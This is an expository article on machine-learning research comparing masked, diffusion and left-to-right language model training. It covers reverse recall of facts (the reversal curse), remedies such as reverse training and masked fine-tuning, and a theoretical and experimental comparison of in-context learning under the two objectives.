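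That may be why reverse recall takes so long to learn. On biographies of 10,000 fictional people, the varying-rate model found the birth date from the name every time, and the name from the birth date 68% of the time. Its accuracy on names kept rising long after its accuracy on birth dates had reached 100%. The left-to-right model never found the right name from the birth date.

The differences are smaller on real text. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia passages and tested them on facts from those passages. One model was Mistral 7B, which was already pretrained, and the others had 100 million parameters and started from scratch.

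| Model | Same order as the passage | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, left to right | 21% | 5.2% |
| Small, left to right | 14% | 4.3% |
| Small, masked at a fixed rate | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Small, masked at a varying rate | 11% | 7.9% |

The varying rate gives the best reverse recall here, but accuracy is still only 7.9%, with some loss of accuracy in the forward direction. Mistral's reverse accuracy was already around 5% when fine-tuning began, so the model learned to recall almost nothing in reverse from the passages.

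### When a fixed rate is enough

Ordinary masked prediction can learn to recall facts in reverse under better conditions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned the larger BERT model, masking the usual 15% of tokens. The training text gave the tested facts in only one order, but gave many other facts in both orders. BERT correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 60.2% of those about invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". Gemma 3, a left-to-right model with 4 billion parameters, scored close to 0% on both.

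*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with bidirectional attention and a fixed masking rate raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

The masking rate therefore doesn't have to vary. Unlike Kitouni and colleagues' small masked models, BERT was pretrained, which may account for much of the difference. A varying rate is still safer for long names, because it hides the whole name more often.

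### Seeing a word and having to predict it

Coda-Forno and colleagues then changed which words could be masked during training. When they never masked the entity that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test, even though the network still had bidirectional attention and its training text still contained both entities.

They also tried the opposite, hiding everything except the second entity. This model was trained on "A > B" many times, always with B visible, but it never predicted B when given "A > [MASK]", even though the fact was in the same order as in training.

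To recall a name from a title, the network must therefore be trained to predict the name while the title is visible. Bidirectional attention alone does not produce this reverse recall. Masked prediction creates such tasks, but left-to-right training does so only if some text puts the title before the name.

A model that merely associated the two entities would also pass the reversal test, so Coda-Forno and colleagues checked for this. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model did not answer "femp" when they asked what glon are more dangerous than, so it had learned the direction of the relation.

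They also argue that the network stores the two directions as separate entries instead of as one fact. The states from which it predicts the missing entity are far apart in the two directions, and a linear probe could not reliably recognize a fact and its reverse as a pair. The distances are weak evidence for separate storage, because one state has to predict the title and the other the name, so they would differ even if both drew on a single stored fact. The probe is somewhat better evidence, though it would miss any nonlinear connection.

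### Poems and parents

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested reverse recall at a larger scale in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They then gave it one line from each of 496 pairs of adjacent lines in famous Chinese poems and asked for the next or previous line, without fine-tuning it for this task.

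| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 51.8% | 45.6% |

The two auto-regressive models lose half or more of their accuracy when asked for the previous line of a poem instead of the next, while LLaDA loses about an eighth. These drops within each model are more informative than comparisons between models, because the models had different training texts. LLaDA is only 8 to 11 points more accurate than the other two on previous lines, and it is much worse at continuing a poem.

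LLaDA does less well on new facts. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained it further on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it on questions that follow the same pattern.

| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |

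He and colleagues conclude that diffusion models have the reversal curse too, but the second question has the lowest score even though it runs in the trained direction. Much of the drop must therefore come from the unfamiliar wording, whether or not the direction changes. Fine-tuning may have added to the imbalance because it hid only the answers, so A was never a target during that stage. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that this matters.

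As a remedy, He and colleagues propose hiding all the tokens of a name together and adding reversed statements and statements about inverse relations. In a comparison on the same questions, these changes raised the two reversed scores by only 1.4 and 3.1 points.

### Remedies that keep left-to-right prediction

An auto-regressive model can learn the reverse direction if its training text puts the title before the name. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this automatically by training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within chosen parts, such as names, in their normal order. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than models given ordinary training with the same total computation.

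Reversed copies of the training text need a marker. Kitouni and colleagues trained a left-to-right model on chains of three entities, where the right answer depends on the direction of the relation. When the reversed copies were unmarked, the model confused the directions in 44% of its answers. Adding delimiter tokens around the reversed text eliminated these errors and raised accuracy to 100%.

Masked fine-tuning, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the words of a fact in their original order. The input contains a masked copy of the fact followed by the intact one, and only the intact copy counts towards the loss. When the network predicts "Daphne Barrington", its context already includes "[MASK] is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The title now comes before the name to be predicted, so the causal mask can stay. Coda-Forno and colleagues applied this method to Gemma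 3 and got 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the invented words. These scores are well above those of ordinary left-to-right training but well below those of BERT, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) change only the training data in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. With this change, a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. They also prove that a single-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from such data, so the causal mask does not make the failure unavoidable.

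It is unclear how often the leading models of late 2026 still fail, because that year's experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even trillions of tokens of training text do not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. Unlike GPT-3, current models can get around the problem by writing out intermediate steps. For example, a model asked for the previous line of a poem can recite the poem from the beginning to find it. This works less well for a question about an obscure parent, because the model first has to think of the right child.

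### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning became known through GPT-3, which answers by continuing the prompt. A masked model can take the same prompt with a [MASK] in place of the answer, or with several masks that it fills in one by one. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) showed that masked language models can learn from examples in this way and generate answers on natural-language tasks.

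Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, compare the two objectives mathematically. In their setting, a task is an unknown rule that connects inputs x to labels y, and a training text is a list of N examples of one task. The model always knows the input whose label it has to predict. With four examples, the objectives differ as follows:

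| Label to predict | Examples visible, auto-regressive | Examples visible, masked |
|---|---|---|
| first | none (not scored) | 2, 3, 4 |
| second | 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
| third | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| fourth | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a model that has trained on T tasks and then sees k examples of a new one. The error is measured relative to the best model of the same type. For both objectives, the limit is at most a constant times

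T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + N^(−1)

where d is the number of entries in x and y together, and s grows with the variety of tasks. The first term falls as the model trains on more tasks, the second and fourth as each task comes with more examples, and the third as the prompt gets longer. More pretraining cannot reduce the third term. If the new task comes from a different family than the training tasks, the limit gains a term proportional to the distance between the families.

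Auto-regressive training makes its early predictions from few examples, but this need not make it much worse, because most positions in a long list have many examples before them. If the error with m examples shrinks like m^(−1/d), its average over all positions is about d/(d − 1) times the error at the end of the list. For 20 inputs and one label, d is 21 and the factor is 1.05. Masked training leaves out a single example, which changes the context by an even smaller amount, of order 1/N.

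### What the theory leaves out

Equal upper limits do not imply equal errors, and these limits are very loose. With d = 21, halving the third term requires about 2 million (2²¹) times as many examples in the prompt, whereas trained networks learn such tasks from a few dozen.

The theory also simplifies both objectives. It assumes the examples are drawn independently from one task, whereas sentences in a real text depend on one another. The network gets no position information, so the order of the examples cannot matter. Its version of masked training hides one label at a time, while BERT hides many tokens at once, including parts of the inputs.

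Liu and colleagues also simplify by leaving out the causal mask. They use the same kind of network for both objectives and change only which examples are visible. In GPT, the mask prevents the first example's hidden state from drawing on the second, even when the model predicts the fourth label. Without this restriction, their theory compares what each prediction may depend on, but not what each hidden state may contain.

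### Learning functions from examples

Liu and colleagues also trained networks from scratch to learn functions from examples. Each prompt used a new random function, so a network could not succeed by memorizing functions. The masked network had bidirectional attention and read each input and its label as a single token. The causal network had GPT-2's design and read each input and its label as separate tokens.

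| Function | Masked network | Causal network | Examples in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 20 inputs | 6 layers, 200,000 steps | 12 layers, 500,000 steps | 0 to 40 |
| Decision tree of depth 4 | 12 layers, 300,000 steps | 12 layers, 200,000 steps | 1 to 40 |
| Small neural network with 100 hidden units | 12 layers, 300,000 steps | 12 layers, 300,000 steps | 0 to 100 |

The two networks had similar errors on all three kinds of function. On weighted sums, their error curves almost coincided. With more than 20 examples, the masked network came close to the accuracy of least squares, the standard method for finding the weights. Least squares is exact here once there are as many examples as weights. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the labels without retraining, the two networks still performed similarly. On decision trees, the masked network did better than standard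 tree-fitting methods when the prompt was long.

The training conditions differed. On weighted sums, the masked network had half as many layers as the causal network and trained for 40% as many steps. It also predicted only 8 labels per prompt, each in a separate copy of the prompt, while the causal network could predict up to 41 in one pass. The experiments therefore show that masked training can produce in-context learning, but they don't show which objective produces it more efficiently. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples during masked training, which their theory does not cover. This probably helped the masked network with short prompts.

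LLaDA is the largest test of a masked objective on natural language. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 65.9 with five examples in the prompt, while Llama 3 8B scored 65.4. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 49.8 with three examples, while Llama 3 8B scored 57.6. Llama 3 had trained on more than six times as much text. Nie and colleagues also trained a masked diffusion model and an auto-regressive model with 1 billion parameters each, using the same design and data. Across these and larger models, the two objectives gave similar results overall on six tasks, though diffusion was stronger on MMLU and school mathematics and weaker on everyday physical reasoning. Such scores combine what a model learned in training with what it learned from the prompt. Testing the same pair of models with and without examples would separate the two.
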